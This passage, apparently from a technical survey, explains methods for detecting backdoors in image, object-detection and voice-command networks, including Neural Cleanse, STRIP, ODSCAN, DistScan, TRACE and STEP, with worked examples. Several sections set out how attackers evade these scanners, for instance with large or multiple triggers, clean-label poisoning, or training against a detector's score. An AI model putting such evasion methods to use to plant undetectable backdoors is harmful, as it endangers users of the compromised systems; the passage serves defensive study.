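Both methods compare the feature vectors $h(x)$ that the network's last layer turns into a class. A backdoored network labels both a real 80 km/h sign and a stop sign with a yellow square "80 km/h", but it uses the digits for the first and the square for the second, so their feature vectors should differ.

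Activation clustering works in four steps:

1. Train the network on all the data and record the feature vector of every example.
2. Sort the examples by label and shorten each vector to about ten numbers that preserve most of the differences.
3. Split each label's examples into two groups with k-means. This procedure assigns every example to the nearer of two centres, moves each centre to the middle of its group, and repeats until the groups stop changing.
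4. Compare the groups. A clean class tends to split into similar halves, and a poisoned one into a large clean group and a small altered one.

Its designers reported almost perfect detection on handwritten digits and on American road signs with stickers.

Spectral signatures gives each example a score. Let $\bar h$ be the average feature vector of a class and $v$ the direction in which the vectors of that class vary most. The outlier score of example $x_i$ is

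$$\tau_i = \left( (h(x_i) - \bar h) \cdot v \right)^2$$

The developer removes the highest-scoring examples, typically 1.5 times the number they think an attacker could have altered, and retrains the network. In the original tests on small photographs, the backdoor hardly worked after retraining.

The score is useful only if the altered examples cause most of the variation. Suppose they make up a share $\varepsilon$ of the class and their average lies a distance $d$ from the clean average. If each group has variance $\sigma^2$ along the line between the averages, the whole class has variance

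$$\sigma^2 + \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\,d^2$$

along that line. Take $\sigma^2 = 1$ and $d = 10$, and suppose the clean pictures vary most between sun and shade, with a variance of 4. If the attacker altered 10% of the class, the variance along the line is 10, so $v$ points towards the altered pictures. The class average then lies 1 from the clean average and 9 from the altered one, which gives typical scores of 1 and 81. If the attacker altered only 1%, the variance along the line is about 2. In that case $v$ follows sun and shade, and the scores reveal nothing about the trigger.

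### Neural Cleanse

Neural Cleanse (2019) examines the finished model, using its weights and a set of clean pictures but no training data. It is the best-known form of trigger inversion, which works backwards from a model to find a small input change that forces one answer. Making the model classify every sign as "80 km/h" should require a large change if it has no backdoor, but only a change about the size of the sticker if it has one.

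The search uses a mask $m$, with a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel, and a pattern $p$ of coloured pixels. Together they change a picture $x$ into

$$x' = (1-m) \odot x + m \odot p$$

where $\odot$ means multiplying pixel by pixel. The picture stays as it was where the mask is 0, and the pattern replaces it where the mask is 1. For each class $t$, the program looks for

$$\min_{m,\,p} \; \sum_{x} \mathcal{L}\left(F_\Theta(x'),\, t\right) + \lambda \sum_{i,j} m_{ij}$$

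The first term is small when the network assigns class $t$ to all the altered pictures, and the second is small when the mask covers few pixels. The program adjusts $\lambda$ during the search to shrink the mask as far as possible while about 99% of the pictures are still classified as $t$. On GTSRB, it has to run this search once for each of the 43 classes.

The result is one mask size per class. To check whether any is suspiciously small, Neural Cleanse uses the median absolute deviation (MAD), which a single extreme value barely affects. In an invented example, seven classes have mask sizes of 14, 62, 70, 75, 78, 81 and 90 pixels.

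- The median is 75.
- The distances from the median are 61, 13, 5, 0, 3, 6 and 15, and their median, the MAD, is 6.
- Multiplying by 1.4826 makes the MAD comparable to a standard deviation, which gives 8.9.
- The smallest mask has an anomaly index of 61 / 8.9 = 6.9. The largest has an index of 15 / 8.9 = 1.7.

The method flags a class if its mask is smaller than the median and its anomaly index is above 2, so it flags the class with the 14-pixel mask. The developer also gets a rough picture of the trigger. In the original tests on digits, traffic signs (GTSRB) and faces, every backdoored model had an index above 3 and every clean model had one below 2.

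An index of 2 is limited evidence of a backdoor, because a clean model can reach it by chance. If mask sizes followed a normal distribution, each clean class would have a 2.3% chance of falling that far below the median. With 43 independent classes, about 63% of clean models would then have at least one false alarm. The clean models in the original tests had fewer false alarms than this, but a developer would have to measure the rate on models like their own.

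An attacker can get past the test by using a larger trigger. In the invented example, the smallest mask might then have 60 pixels instead of 14, and its index would be only 1.7. An attacker can also plant backdoors for four of the seven classes. If the masks then had 12, 14, 15, 16, 70, 78 and 81 pixels, the median would drop to 16 and the MAD to 4, and the smallest mask would have an index of 0.7. The outliers would be the three clean classes, which the method ignores because their masks are large.

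The search may miss a backdoor that works only on stop signs, because it looks for a pattern that makes the model misclassify every kind of sign. The developer could search each pair of true and false classes separately, but GTSRB has 43 × 42 = 1,806 such pairs.

### Stimulating and removing neurons

ABS, or Artificial Brain Stimulation (2019), also requires the model's weights, but it can work with only one clean example per class. It runs a picture through the network, sets one neuron's output to a range of values while holding the others in its layer fixed, and records the score of every class. A neuron is suspicious if raising its output favours the same class in every picture. ABS then searches for an input pattern that activates this neuron, and flags the model if the pattern changes its answers.

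The original evaluation of ABS covered 177 backdoored and 144 clean models and reported detection rates above 90% in most settings. ABS assumes that one neuron can produce most of the backdoor's effect, so an attacker can try to evade it by spreading the effect over many neurons. Independent testing was difficult at first because the only public version was limited to models for one small image dataset, as Wenger and colleagues found when choosing defences to test.

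Fine-pruning (2018) is meant to remove a backdoor without first checking whether there is one. BadNets had earlier reported groups of neurons that were active only when a picture contained the trigger. Fine-pruning ranks neurons by their average activity on clean pictures, removes the least active until accuracy begins to fall, and fine-tunes the rest on clean pictures. The developer therefore needs the model's weights and some data they can trust.

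In the original experiments, fine-pruning reduced the success rate of a traffic sign backdoor from about 99% to 29%. Its inventors showed that an attacker could defeat pruning alone by training the backdoor into neurons that the network also uses for clean pictures, so they added the fine-tuning step. According to a textbook from eCampusOntario, such repairs work well for convolutional networks in computer vision but have limitations against more complex triggers.

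### Why sunglasses got past these methods

The early tests mostly used digital triggers. Wenger and colleagues ran four defences, using the inventors' code, on face recognition models with six of their physical triggers, leaving out the earrings. They again used ten models for each object and a poisoning rate of 25%. The table shows the results for three of the defences, in per cent.

| Trigger | Backdoored models flagged by Neural Cleanse | Altered photographs found by spectral signatures | Altered photographs found by activation clustering |
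|---|---|---|---|
| Dot stickers | 60 | 44 | 43 |
| Sunglasses | 10 | 41 | 47 |
| Tattoo, outline | 0 | 43 | 54 |
| Tattoo, filled in | 0 | 44 | 48 |
| White tape | 30 | 41 | 41 |
| Bandana | 0 | 45 | 42 |

Neural Cleanse flagged 10 of the 60 models. It assumes that a small pattern at a fixed place can set off the backdoor. A bandana is large and lies differently in every photograph, so the smallest pattern that imitates it probably covers about as many pixels as the pattern for a clean class. The dot stickers are small, which fits their higher detection rate.

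Activation clustering wrongly flagged 58% to 74% of the clean photographs and correctly flagged a smaller share of the altered ones. The method relies on the trigger activating different neurons than clean photographs do. Wenger and colleagues found correlations of 0.33 to 0.86 between neuron activity on photographs with and without a trigger. They think that real objects, unlike an artificial block of pixels, resemble things the network already recognises in clean photographs.

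The high poisoning rate may have mattered as much as the physical objects. At 25%, the target person had about 140 altered photographs and roughly 43 clean ones, so around three quarters were altered. Both data checks treat the unusual minority as suspect, but here the clean photographs were the minority. Repeating the test at a much lower rate, with enough photographs per person, would show which explanation is right.

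When Wenger and colleagues removed the photographs that spectral signatures had flagged and retrained the model, the attack success rate fell by less than 2%. This is unsurprising because about 80 of the 140 altered photographs would have remained, a poisoning rate of roughly 16%, and most of these triggers already work well at 15%.

The fourth defence, STRIP, blends each incoming picture with others while the model is in use. It detected 11% to 41% of the photographs with a trigger. STRIP depends on the trigger staying visible after blending, which is true of a bright block of pixels but less so of a tattoo.

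An attacker can also keep the trigger out of the training data. In *Towards Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in the Physical World*, Dao, Le and colleagues (2024) used sunglasses as the trigger but added only faint changes to correctly labelled photographs of the target person, none of which showed the sunglasses. They computed the changes so that training on the altered photographs pushes the network in the same direction as training on falsely labelled pictures of another person in sunglasses. With 10% of the target's photographs altered, the stronger version of the attack succeeded 98% to 100% of the time on five pairs of people. When the trigger was a tennis ball meant to make the network misclassify cats, the attack succeeded only 10% to 36% of the time.

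Dao and colleagues report that representative defences cannot easily stop this attack, because it breaks their core assumptions. The training data contains no false labels, and no group of pictures shares a visible trigger. The attack also works on only one person, while Neural Cleanse searches for a pattern that works on everyone.

One of their observations suggests a simpler check, which is to remove training pictures that resemble the trigger. For one pair of people, the sunglasses worked 26% of the time in a network trained without any pictures of the trigger. The researchers think this was because the target wore similar-looking eyeglasses in some photographs. When they removed the pictures that most resembled the trigger, the success rate dropped sharply. But a developer can do this only if they can guess the trigger.

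### Why object detectors are harder to scan

Doan and colleagues tested existing defences on detectors with physical triggers and concluded that the defences were ill-equipped to protect them. Many defences assume that each picture has one label. In a street scene, a trigger may change the label of one sign while the detector correctly finds twenty other objects, so a method designed to detect a change in a single label has no obvious output to check.

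Searching for the trigger is also a bigger task. A detector trained on COCO recognises 80 classes, so there are 80 × 79 = 6,320 ways to misread one class as another, not counting attacks that make objects vanish or appear. The trigger may be on the object, beside it or anywhere else in the picture. *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models* (2025) notes that detectors have separate parts for drawing boxes and naming objects, which allows more sophisticated attacks.

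Scanners can also raise false alarms. In slides on their scanner ODSCAN, Cheng and colleagues note that it is easy to find patches that fool an object detector even when it has no backdoor, which they call natural adversarial patches. A scanner that treats every effective patch as evidence of a backdoor would therefore flag many clean models.

ODSCAN (2024) adapts trigger inversion to detectors and limits the search in several ways:

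1. It runs the detector on a few clean pictures and selects the pairs of classes most likely to be part of an attack.
2. For each pair, it searches for a patch that makes the detector misread one class as the other. It restricts the patch to a polygon by adjusting the positions of four corners, so it can also find triangles, which defeat the usual inversion methods.
3. It checks how often the patch works and how confident the detector is in each box. These two measures help to separate planted triggers from natural adversarial patches.

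To scan a model with ODSCAN, the developer needs its weights and a few clean pictures. Reese and colleagues report that a scan takes a few hundred seconds. ODSCAN's average accuracy was 94% on 594 models from the US programme's competitions, compared with 61% for earlier methods. Because 304 of the models were clean, calling every model clean would have been 51% accurate.

Even 94% accuracy is too low for screening a large model hub. If one model in 1,000 had a backdoor, a scanner that was right 94% of the time on both clean and backdoored models would flag about 60 clean models for every backdoored one.

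ODSCAN looks for patches because, as Reese and colleagues argue, other triggers are hard to produce physically. Researchers have since built exceptions. The *CIS-BA* attack makes a detector misread or miss a person who is holding an umbrella overhead. Its developers relabelled people in 1,779 of COCO's 118,287 training pictures and changed no pixels. They argue that Django, another inversion method for detectors, would fail because there is no small pattern to reconstruct, but they give no test figures for Django. *Phantom* also claims to remain effective under existing defences. Checking the *CIS-BA* labels by hand could still catch that attack, since some people under umbrellas were labelled "stop sign".

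### Scanners that don't look for a trigger

Module inconsistency analysis checks a two-stage object detector for backdoors by comparing the outputs of its two stages, without reconstructing the trigger. If a backdoor affects only one stage, the outputs should differ more than in a clean detector. *Towards Robust Object Detection* (2024) introduced the method and also uses it to repair the detector, by resetting the weights of the affected part and fine-tuning on a small clean dataset. The paper reports a 90% improvement in backdoor removal over fine-tuning alone, with less than 4% loss of accuracy on clean data. The method doesn't apply to one-stage detectors such as YOLO.

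DistScan, from *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift*, looks at the many rough boxes a detector produces before it discards duplicates. In a clean detector, the classes of these boxes should be about as common as the same classes in the training data. Training a backdoor shifts the proportions, apparently even on clean pictures. DistScan measures the shift between the detector's proportions $B$ and those of the training data $R$ by the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

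$$D = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_c B_c \ln\frac{B_c}{M_c} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_c R_c \ln\frac{R_c}{M_c}, \qquad M_c = \tfrac{1}{2}(B_c + R_c)$$

Suppose the training data contain 50% people, 30% cars and 20% signs. If a detector's rough boxes are 48% people, 31% cars and 21% signs, the divergence is 0.0002. If they are 70% people, 18% cars and 12% signs, the divergence is 0.021, about a hundred times as large.

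The researchers compared DistScan with ODSCAN and module inconsistency analysis on 288 object detectors. They used three attacks that affect whole scenes: SPONGE, which floods the output with false objects; BLINDING, which makes the detector treat everything as background; and BadDet's attack that changes the label of every object. Half the models in each test were backdoored, so guessing would score 50%. The ranges cover different detectors and image collections.

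| Attack | DistScan | Module inconsistency, Faster R-CNN only | ODSCAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPONGE | 92–100% | 50% | 50% |
| BLINDING | 94–100% | 78–89% | 50% |
| Every object renamed | 92–100% | 58–86% | 50% |

ODSCAN classified every model as clean. It searches for a single-colour patch that changes one particular class into another, and these attacks have no such pair of classes. Increasing the search from 30 to 100 steps made no difference.

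Module inconsistency analysis failed on SPONGE. Its AUROC, the chance that a random backdoored model scores higher than a random clean one, was 0.00, so every backdoored model scored lower than every clean one. Flagging low scores instead of high ones would have separated them perfectly, but a developer who does not know which attack to expect cannot know which scores to flag.

DistScan's results are less certain than they appear in the table. The researchers set each method's threshold to the value that gave the best accuracy on the same models they were testing, which a developer with one suspicious model can't do. They also kept only backdoors that almost completely ruined detection when the trigger was present, so they didn't test weaker ones. Most settings produced no false alarms, but each had only 18 clean models, so the actual false alarm rate could be as high as about 15%.

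Small changes to DistScan also had large effects. On Faster R-CNN models trained on COCO, it ignores boxes with a confidence below 0.0005. Raising this limit to 0.001 reduced DistScan's average accuracy from 95% to 68%. Using whole pictures instead of cropped objects had a similar effect.

A further test used 360 models and included attacks on single objects and two more detector types. DistScan's average AUROC was 0.87, compared with 0.73 for module inconsistency analysis and 0.58 for ODSCAN. These attacks are much closer to those ODSCAN was designed for, so its low score is hard to reconcile with its 94% accuracy on the competition models. The score is possibly low because ODSCAN's search assumes a patch of one colour, while a trigger may be a chessboard pattern.

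DistScan needs the rough boxes and the class frequencies of the training data, but not the weights. An attacker who supplies the model may also supply false frequencies that match the backdoored detector. Scanners that need the weights are no use to a customer who can only send pictures to a model on someone else's server, as *ODPure* (2026) points out.

### Retraining a suspect detector

A developer who can't tell whether a detector has a backdoor could fine-tune it on trusted pictures as a precaution. Dunnett and colleagues tested this on traffic sign detectors backdoored with BadDet and their own BadDet+. They used 50 or 100 clean pictures, which they report as about 2% and 4% of the clean training data, and repeated each test with ten random selections.

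Besides ordinary fine-tuning, they tried a version called FT-SAM, which looks for weights that keep the loss low even when they change slightly:

$$\min_{\Theta} \; \max_{\|\delta\| \leq \rho} \; \mathcal{L}(\Theta + \delta)$$

Here $\delta$ is the worst small change to the weights, of size at most $\rho$. This is meant to move the network further from its backdoored state than ordinary fine-tuning does.

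Neither version was reliable. In most cases, BadDet+ still hid more than 40% of the signs that carried a trigger. In attacks that make the detector misread signs, BadDet usually survived better than BadDet+. Of these attacks, only BadDet on the FCOS detector stopped posing a significant threat, and only after FT-SAM.

A hundred pictures is very few, though, and more clean data may help against some attacks. When Chan and colleagues fine-tuned detectors on an entire new image collection, renaming attacks mostly stopped working, but vanishing attacks largely survived. Dunnett and colleagues did not test pruning, because existing methods are designed for convolutional classifiers and would need careful reworking for detectors. They knew of no repair method designed for object detectors that works on all types.

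### Voice command recognisers

Researchers have also tested some of these methods on speech. The original fine-pruning experiments included a network that recognised spoken words from spectrograms. Fine-pruning cut the backdoor's success rate from about 77% to 2%, a much better result than on traffic signs. Fine-tuning alone left the rate at over 40%.

The meta-classifier MNTD (2021) was designed to work on several kinds of data, including Google's Speech Commands. The developer trains many small models, some clean and some with varied backdoors, and then trains a second classifier to tell them apart by their outputs. This requires some clean data and a lot of computing, but not the suspect model's weights. MNTD's reported average AUROC across speech, images, text and other data was 97%.

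These results predate the attacks with generated voices. Whether trigger inversion would work on such a recogniser depends on the trigger's shape in the spectrogram. A small mask could cover a steady tone, so Neural Cleanse should have a fair chance of finding it. The sound of rain would need a large mask, and a converted voice adds no separate pattern for a mask to isolate.

The data checks may work better than the low poisoning rates suggest, because they examine each class separately. Koffas and colleagues altered only 80 recordings, or 0.59% of their training set, but if the ten words were equally common, those 80 made up between 5% and 6% of the recordings labelled "off". If an attacker needed only 20 altered recordings, that share would fall to about 1.5%, and at that level an outlier score can easily reflect some difference other than the poisoning, such as that between male and female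 speakers.

### What tests on known attacks can show

All the detection rates above come from models that researchers backdoored with attacks they had chosen. A high rate shows that the method detects those attacks when someone reuses them unchanged. It doesn't measure how well the method detects other attacks, as ODSCAN's results on scene-wide backdoors show.

An attacker can also read about the detector before training the model. If $s(\Theta)$ is the score that a scanner gives to a model with weights $\Theta$, an attacker who controls the training can try to solve

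$$\min_{\Theta} \; \mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{backdoor}} + \mu\, s(\Theta)$$

where $\mu$ sets how much importance they give to avoiding detection. DistScan's score would be fairly easy to include, because it requires only clean pictures and the proportions of the classes. The attacker could penalise any shift in those proportions while training the backdoor.

A more informative test gives the attacker full knowledge of the method and measures how well the backdoor still works after the attacker tries to hide it. MNTD needed a hardened version to withstand this test, and that version reached an AUROC of about 90%. This figure covers only the evasion strategies tested. An alarm from one of these scanners is a good reason for a developer to investigate a model, but the lack of an alarm is much weaker evidence that the model is clean.

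## Detection during use: checking each image or recording

A backdoor that passes every check before release still does nothing until its trigger appears in an image or recording, which software can then examine. Most detection methods disturb the input and check whether the model's answer changes. Laying another picture faintly over a clean stop sign makes a classifier less certain. If the sign carries a trigger, the answer usually stays stable, because the trigger tends to dominate whatever else is in the picture. Some audio triggers show the opposite pattern, because a slight echo that wouldn't affect a clean command stops them from working.

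Many of these methods need only the model's outputs and a few clean examples, so a developer can add them to a model bought from someone else. But they have to run for as long as the device is in use, so even small error rates and delays add up.

### STRIP

The best-known method comes from Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*. For each incoming picture, the program makes $N$ copies and blends each with a different clean picture. The classifier then gives copy $n$ a probability $p_{n,c}$ for each class $c$. STRIP computes the entropy $h_n$ of each prediction, a standard measure of uncertainty, and averages the results:

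$$h_n = -\sum_{c} p_{n,c}\log_2 p_{n,c}, \qquad H = \frac{h_1 + h_2 + \dots + h_N}{N}$$

The average is 0 if the classifier is certain about every copy. With the 43 classes of the traffic sign dataset GTSRB, it can be at most 5.4.

STRIP flags pictures whose average entropy, $H$, falls below a threshold. The developer measures $H$ for clean pictures, fits a normal distribution, and sets the threshold so that a chosen share of clean pictures, the false alarm rate, will fall below it. This requires no examples of the trigger. On GTSRB, clean pictures had a mean $H$ of 0.53, and the threshold for a 1% false alarm rate was 0.081.

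In this invented example with three copies, the classifier gives all the probability to two classes.

| Copy | Clean sign: probabilities | Entropy | Sign with trigger: probabilities | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 and 0.10 | 0.47 | 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.60 and 0.40 | 0.97 | 1.00 and 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 0.98 and 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.98 and 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Average | | 0.53 | | 0.07 |

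STRIP would flag the sign with the trigger at a threshold of 0.081 but miss it at 0.034, the threshold for a 0.5% false alarm rate.

The formula measures how certain the classifier is about each copy but does not measure whether the copies get the same answer. If the classifier labelled the three copies "stop", "give way" and "80 km/h" with complete certainty, the average would be 0 and STRIP would raise an alarm, even though the answers vary as they should for a clean picture.

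Gao and colleagues tested STRIP on 2,000 clean GTSRB pictures and 2,000 with a digital trigger, using 100 copies of each. It missed none of the triggers, even at a 0.5% false alarm rate. On handwritten digits with a small square, it missed 1.85% at a 1% false alarm rate, although Gao and colleagues write in the paper's text that this setting always kept misses below 1%.

The method also worked against large triggers, which can defeat Neural Cleanse. In a test on small photographs, the trigger was a semi-transparent Hello Kitty picture covering the whole image, and the entropies of clean and triggered pictures still didn't overlap. The gap was narrow, though, as the highest entropy for a triggered picture was 0.0024 and the lowest for a clean one was 0.0035.

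The method also works on sound. *Design and Evaluation of a Multi-Domain Trojan Detection Method* (Gao, Kim and colleagues, 2019) reports that it missed an average of 3.55% of triggered voice commands at a 3% false alarm rate.

### Triggers that escape STRIP

STRIP relies on the trigger overriding everything else in the picture, but an attacker can make the backdoor respond to a sticker only on certain classes. Gao and colleagues trained such a backdoor on photographs. It succeeded 98.2% of the time on seven classes, including cars and dogs, but less than 20% of the time on ships and trucks. They conclude that STRIP appears ineffective against such triggers, probably because blending in a ship weakens the trigger, so the classifier's answer varies much as it would for a clean picture. STRIP could also miss a sticker that works only on stop signs.

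Real objects are another weakness: STRIP missed most of the physical triggers in the face recognition tests by Wenger and colleagues.

Some backdoors have no separate trigger that could survive the blending. *CIS-BA* uses the position of an umbrella over a person's head, and its average success rates in real videos were above 95%. Detector Cleanse, a relative of STRIP for object detectors, caught five of 30 triggered samples when the backdoor made the detector misread the person, and one of 30 when it made the person vanish. The developers of the attack think that adding features from other objects breaks the spatial relation, so the stability that Detector Cleanse relies on never appears.

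An attacker who controls the training can also manipulate the entropy directly. Gao and colleagues tried this by adding blended copies of triggered pictures to the training data with random labels. The backdoor still worked 99.95% of the time, and clean and triggered pictures had similar entropies. But all the clean values were above 3.0, close to the maximum of 3.3 for ten classes, so a developer setting the threshold would notice the anomaly. *Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) removes this clue with extra terms in the training loss that keep the entropies near their original values. The backdoor then worked 95.2% of the time instead of almost 100%, and clean accuracy fell from 99.1% to 97.4%.

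### Cutting out the suspicious region

SentiNet (2018) looks for the trigger itself. According to Gao and colleagues, it finds the region of the picture that most affects the classifier's answer, cuts it out and pastes it onto other pictures whose correct labels are known. If the classifier then misreads many of them with high confidence, the region probably contains a trigger. Gao and colleagues cite a miss rate of 5.74% and a false alarm rate of 6.04%. SentiNet works less well with large triggers because they cover most of the picture underneath, which makes the test hard to interpret.

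According to Xin and Lv, Februus (2020) locates the suspected region with Grad-CAM and removes that region before classification. Grad-CAM maps which parts of a picture affect the answer, and it typically needs access to the model's inner workings.

Both methods have trouble with traffic signs. On a clean speed limit sign, the most influential region is probably the number. Pasting a large "80" onto other signs could fool even a classifier without a backdoor, and removing the number would make the sign unreadable. When the trigger is a relation between objects, neither method has an obvious region to cut out. *CIS-BA* mapped the influential regions in its triggered pictures and found no suspicious hot spot.

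### TRACE for object detectors

STRIP's single average gives little information about the separate objects in a street scene. *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models* presents TRACE, a method that uses only the detector's outputs and checks separately for false objects and vanished objects.

TRACE finds false objects by blending the picture with 30 different backgrounds and measuring how much the detector's confidence in each object varies. Detectors partly rely on the surroundings to recognise real objects, so their confidence in those objects changes with the background, while their confidence in a trigger hardly changes.

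This check alone would flag ordinary stop signs, which look so uniform that detectors recognise them against almost any background, just as they do triggers. TRACE therefore compares each suspicious object with a reference picture of its class and ignores the object if the two look similar enough.

To find triggers that hide objects, TRACE pastes stop signs at random places in an image over 50 rounds and records the detector's confidence in them. In a clean image, the confidence stays high everywhere. Near a trigger, it drops sharply unless the pasted sign covers the trigger completely. Covering the trigger may also make a hidden object reappear.

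The researchers tested seven attacks on YOLOv5 detectors with synthetic traffic sign pictures. TRACE had an average AUROC of 0.914, compared with 0.651 for Detector Cleanse and 0.538 for STRIP. Guessing would give 0.5. For a backdoor triggered by two ordinary objects appearing together, TRACE's AUROC was 0.853.

AUROC doesn't show how many false alarms a driver would get. TRACE's F1 score, which combines the share of triggers found with the share of alarms that are correct, was 0.90 on these pictures. If half the pictures had a trigger and misses were as common as false alarms, TRACE would have missed 10% of the triggers and flagged 10% of the clean pictures.

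The paper also claims that TRACE resists attackers who know how it works. To test this, the researchers trained backdoors with a penalty for the differences that TRACE measures. With the strongest penalty, TRACE's AUROC fell to between 0.59 and 0.62, not much better than guessing, while the attacks still succeeded 58% to 73% of the time. The 73% was for making the detector report an object that isn't there, an attack that often needs to succeed in only a few frames. An attacker might accept that rate to be almost undetectable.

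### SpeechGuard

A free copy of the SpeechGuard paper appeared online only in July 2026, but Xin and Lv wrote it for a 2024 conference, so its tests don't include the later attacks with generated voices. SpeechGuard applies STRIP to voice commands with one important change. Recordings differ in loudness, so the same added sound could drown out a quiet command and barely affect a loud one. SpeechGuard therefore scales each added sound $p$ to the recording $x$:

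$$x' = x + \alpha p, \qquad \alpha = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_t x_t^2}{10^{q/10}\sum_t p_t^2}}$$

Xin and Lv set $q$ to 10 decibels, so the added sound always has a tenth of the recording's power. They used 1,000 clean recordings to set the threshold.

The tests used three triggers on two networks that recognise ten words from Speech Commands: random noise, an environmental sound such as a whistle, and a tone labelled ultrasonic. The tone is at 6 kHz, which most people hear easily. The table shows the share of triggered recordings that the check missed.

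| Network | Trigger | Missed at 1% false alarms | Missed at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | Random noise | 0% | 0% |
| Convolutional | Environmental sound | 1.5% | 0.75% |
| Convolutional | 6 kHz tone | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| LSTM | Random noise | 2.9% | 2.6% |
| LSTM | Environmental sound | 16.1% | 6.5% |
| LSTM | 6 kHz tone | 10.0% | 5.2% |

The type of network affects detection more than the trigger does. A developer whose device uses an LSTM would have to accept five times as many false alarms to reduce misses to a few per cent.

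SpeechGuard then tries to recover the spoken word instead of rejecting the recording. A second network produces a mask for the spectrogram, which keeps the points where speech is stronger than the trigger and sets the others to zero. On Speech Commands, this reduced the attack success rate from at least 98% to between 1% and 4%. The recogniser identified the right word in 94% to 95% of recordings with the tone and 86% to 87% of those with the environmental sound, but only 61% of those with random noise. Random noise spreads over the whole spectrogram, so the mask also removes much of the speech.

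Cleaning also lowers accuracy on recordings that never had a trigger. When Xin and Lv put clean Speech Commands recordings through the masks designed for random noise, accuracy fell by 32 to 36 percentage points. With the other two masks, it fell by at most 11 points.

The mask network was trained on 100 triggered recordings that the check had already caught, paired with clean speech. A device would therefore have to detect many attacks before it could clean any recordings, and somebody would have to find suitable clean speech to pair with them. The paper reports no over-the-air test.

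### STEP

Audio triggers that change the whole recording often don't survive the mixing that STRIP and SpeechGuard use. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *STEP*, therefore combine two kinds of disturbance:

- Mixing the recording with another person's speech usually changes the answer for a clean recording, but may not if there is a strong trigger.
- Small changes such as noise, echo or a different speed usually leave the answer for a clean recording alone, but may disable a delicate trigger.

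STEP uses 15 mixtures and 11 small changes per recording and notes only whether the predicted label changes, so it also works on services that don't reveal probabilities. Two detectors trained on clean recordings convert the patterns of changes into scores $s_{\text{mix}}$ and $s_{\text{small}}$, and STEP combines them:

$$s = \beta\, s_{\text{mix}} + (1-\beta)\, s_{\text{small}}, \qquad \beta = \frac{1/\sigma_{\text{mix}}^2}{1/\sigma_{\text{mix}}^2 + 1/\sigma_{\text{small}}^2}$$

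Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of each score on clean recordings, so the steadier score gets more weight.

The main test used seven attacks, each with a poisoning rate of 20%, on a network that recognises 251 speakers. The equal error rate in the table is the error rate at the threshold where the share of missed triggers equals the share of false alarms.

| Trigger | STRIP, equal error rate | STEP, equal error rate |
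|---|---|---|
| Steady tone | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| Ultrasonic tone | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Environmental sound | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Raised pitch with masking sound | 14.5% | 8.5% |
| Emotional voice | 29.7% | 6.8% |
| Music-style effects | 19.0% | 8.1% |
| Echo of a particular room | 30.2% | 7.5% |
| Average | 13.5% | 4.5% |

Both methods detect added sounds almost perfectly. STEP does better on triggers that change the voice or the echo, almost entirely because of the small disturbances. With only the small disturbances, its AUROC was 0.94 for both the emotional voice and the room echo, compared with 0.57 and 0.58 with only mixing.

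Detection methods designed for images can fail on audio for simple reasons. SCALE-UP, for example, amplifies an input and checks whether the classifier's answer stays the same. On sound it did no better than guessing, because the recognisers first adjust every recording to a standard loudness, which cancels the amplification.

When Wang and colleagues tested STEP on voice commands, its equal error rate was 4.4% on one network, but 10.6% on a convolutional network and 11.7% on a recurrent one. At the last two rates, STEP may be wrong about roughly one recording in ten on a simple command recogniser.

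STEP is the only one of these audio methods with a reported over-the-air test. The researchers played triggered recordings through a loudspeaker in a meeting room and captured them with three phones. The 180 recordings covered three triggers, and STEP detected every one in which the attack succeeded. But all 180 contained a trigger, so a detector that flagged everything would have scored the same. Playing clean commands through the same loudspeaker would help show whether STEP flags those too, since echo and playback might make them look suspicious.

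Wang and colleagues didn't test an attacker who trains against STEP. They expect such an attacker to struggle, because a trigger strong enough to survive small changes should also dominate the mixtures. The results for TRACE are a reason to doubt this until somebody tests it.

### False alarms at 30 frames a second

A camera that takes 30 pictures a second takes 108,000 an hour, so a 1% false alarm rate means 1,080 false alarms an hour. Reducing that to one an hour would require a rate of about 0.001%.

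None of these tests comes close to showing such a low rate. Even if a method raises no false alarms on 2,000 independent clean pictures, its true rate could plausibly be 0.15%, or 2.7 false alarms a minute. GTSRB's pictures aren't independent, so the same result on 2,000 of them would leave room for an even higher rate.

The software could check only pictures in which it has found a sign. If a car passes two signs a minute and each is in view for 130 frames, a 1% false alarm rate means 2.6 false alarms a minute. The software could also wait for three alarms in a row before reacting. If errors were independent, three false alarms in a row would occur only once in about nine hours of continuous checking. But an unusual sign that raises one false alarm will probably raise several, and waiting gives a real trigger more time to affect the car.

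Voice devices can have fewer false alarms because they can run the check only after recognising a command. With a 1% false alarm rate, a kitchen device that receives 20 commands a day would have one false alarm every five days. STEP had a 10.6% rate on one command recogniser, which would mean about two false alarms a day.

Triggers are also very rare, so nearly all alarms would be false. If a car drives for an hour a day and checks 30 images a second, a 1% false alarm rate produces about 394,000 false alarms a year. The car might encounter only one triggered sign in that time.

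### The extra computing time

At 30 frames a second, the car has 33 milliseconds to process each frame. Gao and colleagues measured STRIP on a small GTSRB classifier that takes 4.63 milliseconds per picture. Ten copies were enough to separate clean and triggered pictures, and running them together took 6.1 milliseconds, compared with 46 if run one after another. Classifying and checking one sign therefore takes 10.8 milliseconds. If three signs are in view and the software handles them in turn, it needs 32 milliseconds, which leaves about 1 millisecond for finding the signs.

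TRACE is much slower because it runs the whole detector on the whole picture. Its 30 backgrounds and 50 rounds of pasted signs add 80 runs to the original one, assuming one run per round. At the 5.1 milliseconds per run measured earlier for YOLOv5 on a fast graphics card, 81 consecutive runs take 413 milliseconds, or about 12 frames. A car at 50 km/h travels nearly 6 metres in that time. On the ordinary processor from the same comparison, the check would take 8 seconds and the car would travel 112 metres.

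STEP needs 26 extra runs per recording. If a small device takes 20 milliseconds per run and can't do several at once, that adds about half a second to each command. Wang and colleagues consider the extra computation modest because the runs can be done together. The server-class graphics cards they used can do this, but a battery-powered chip is less able to.

### What to do after an alarm

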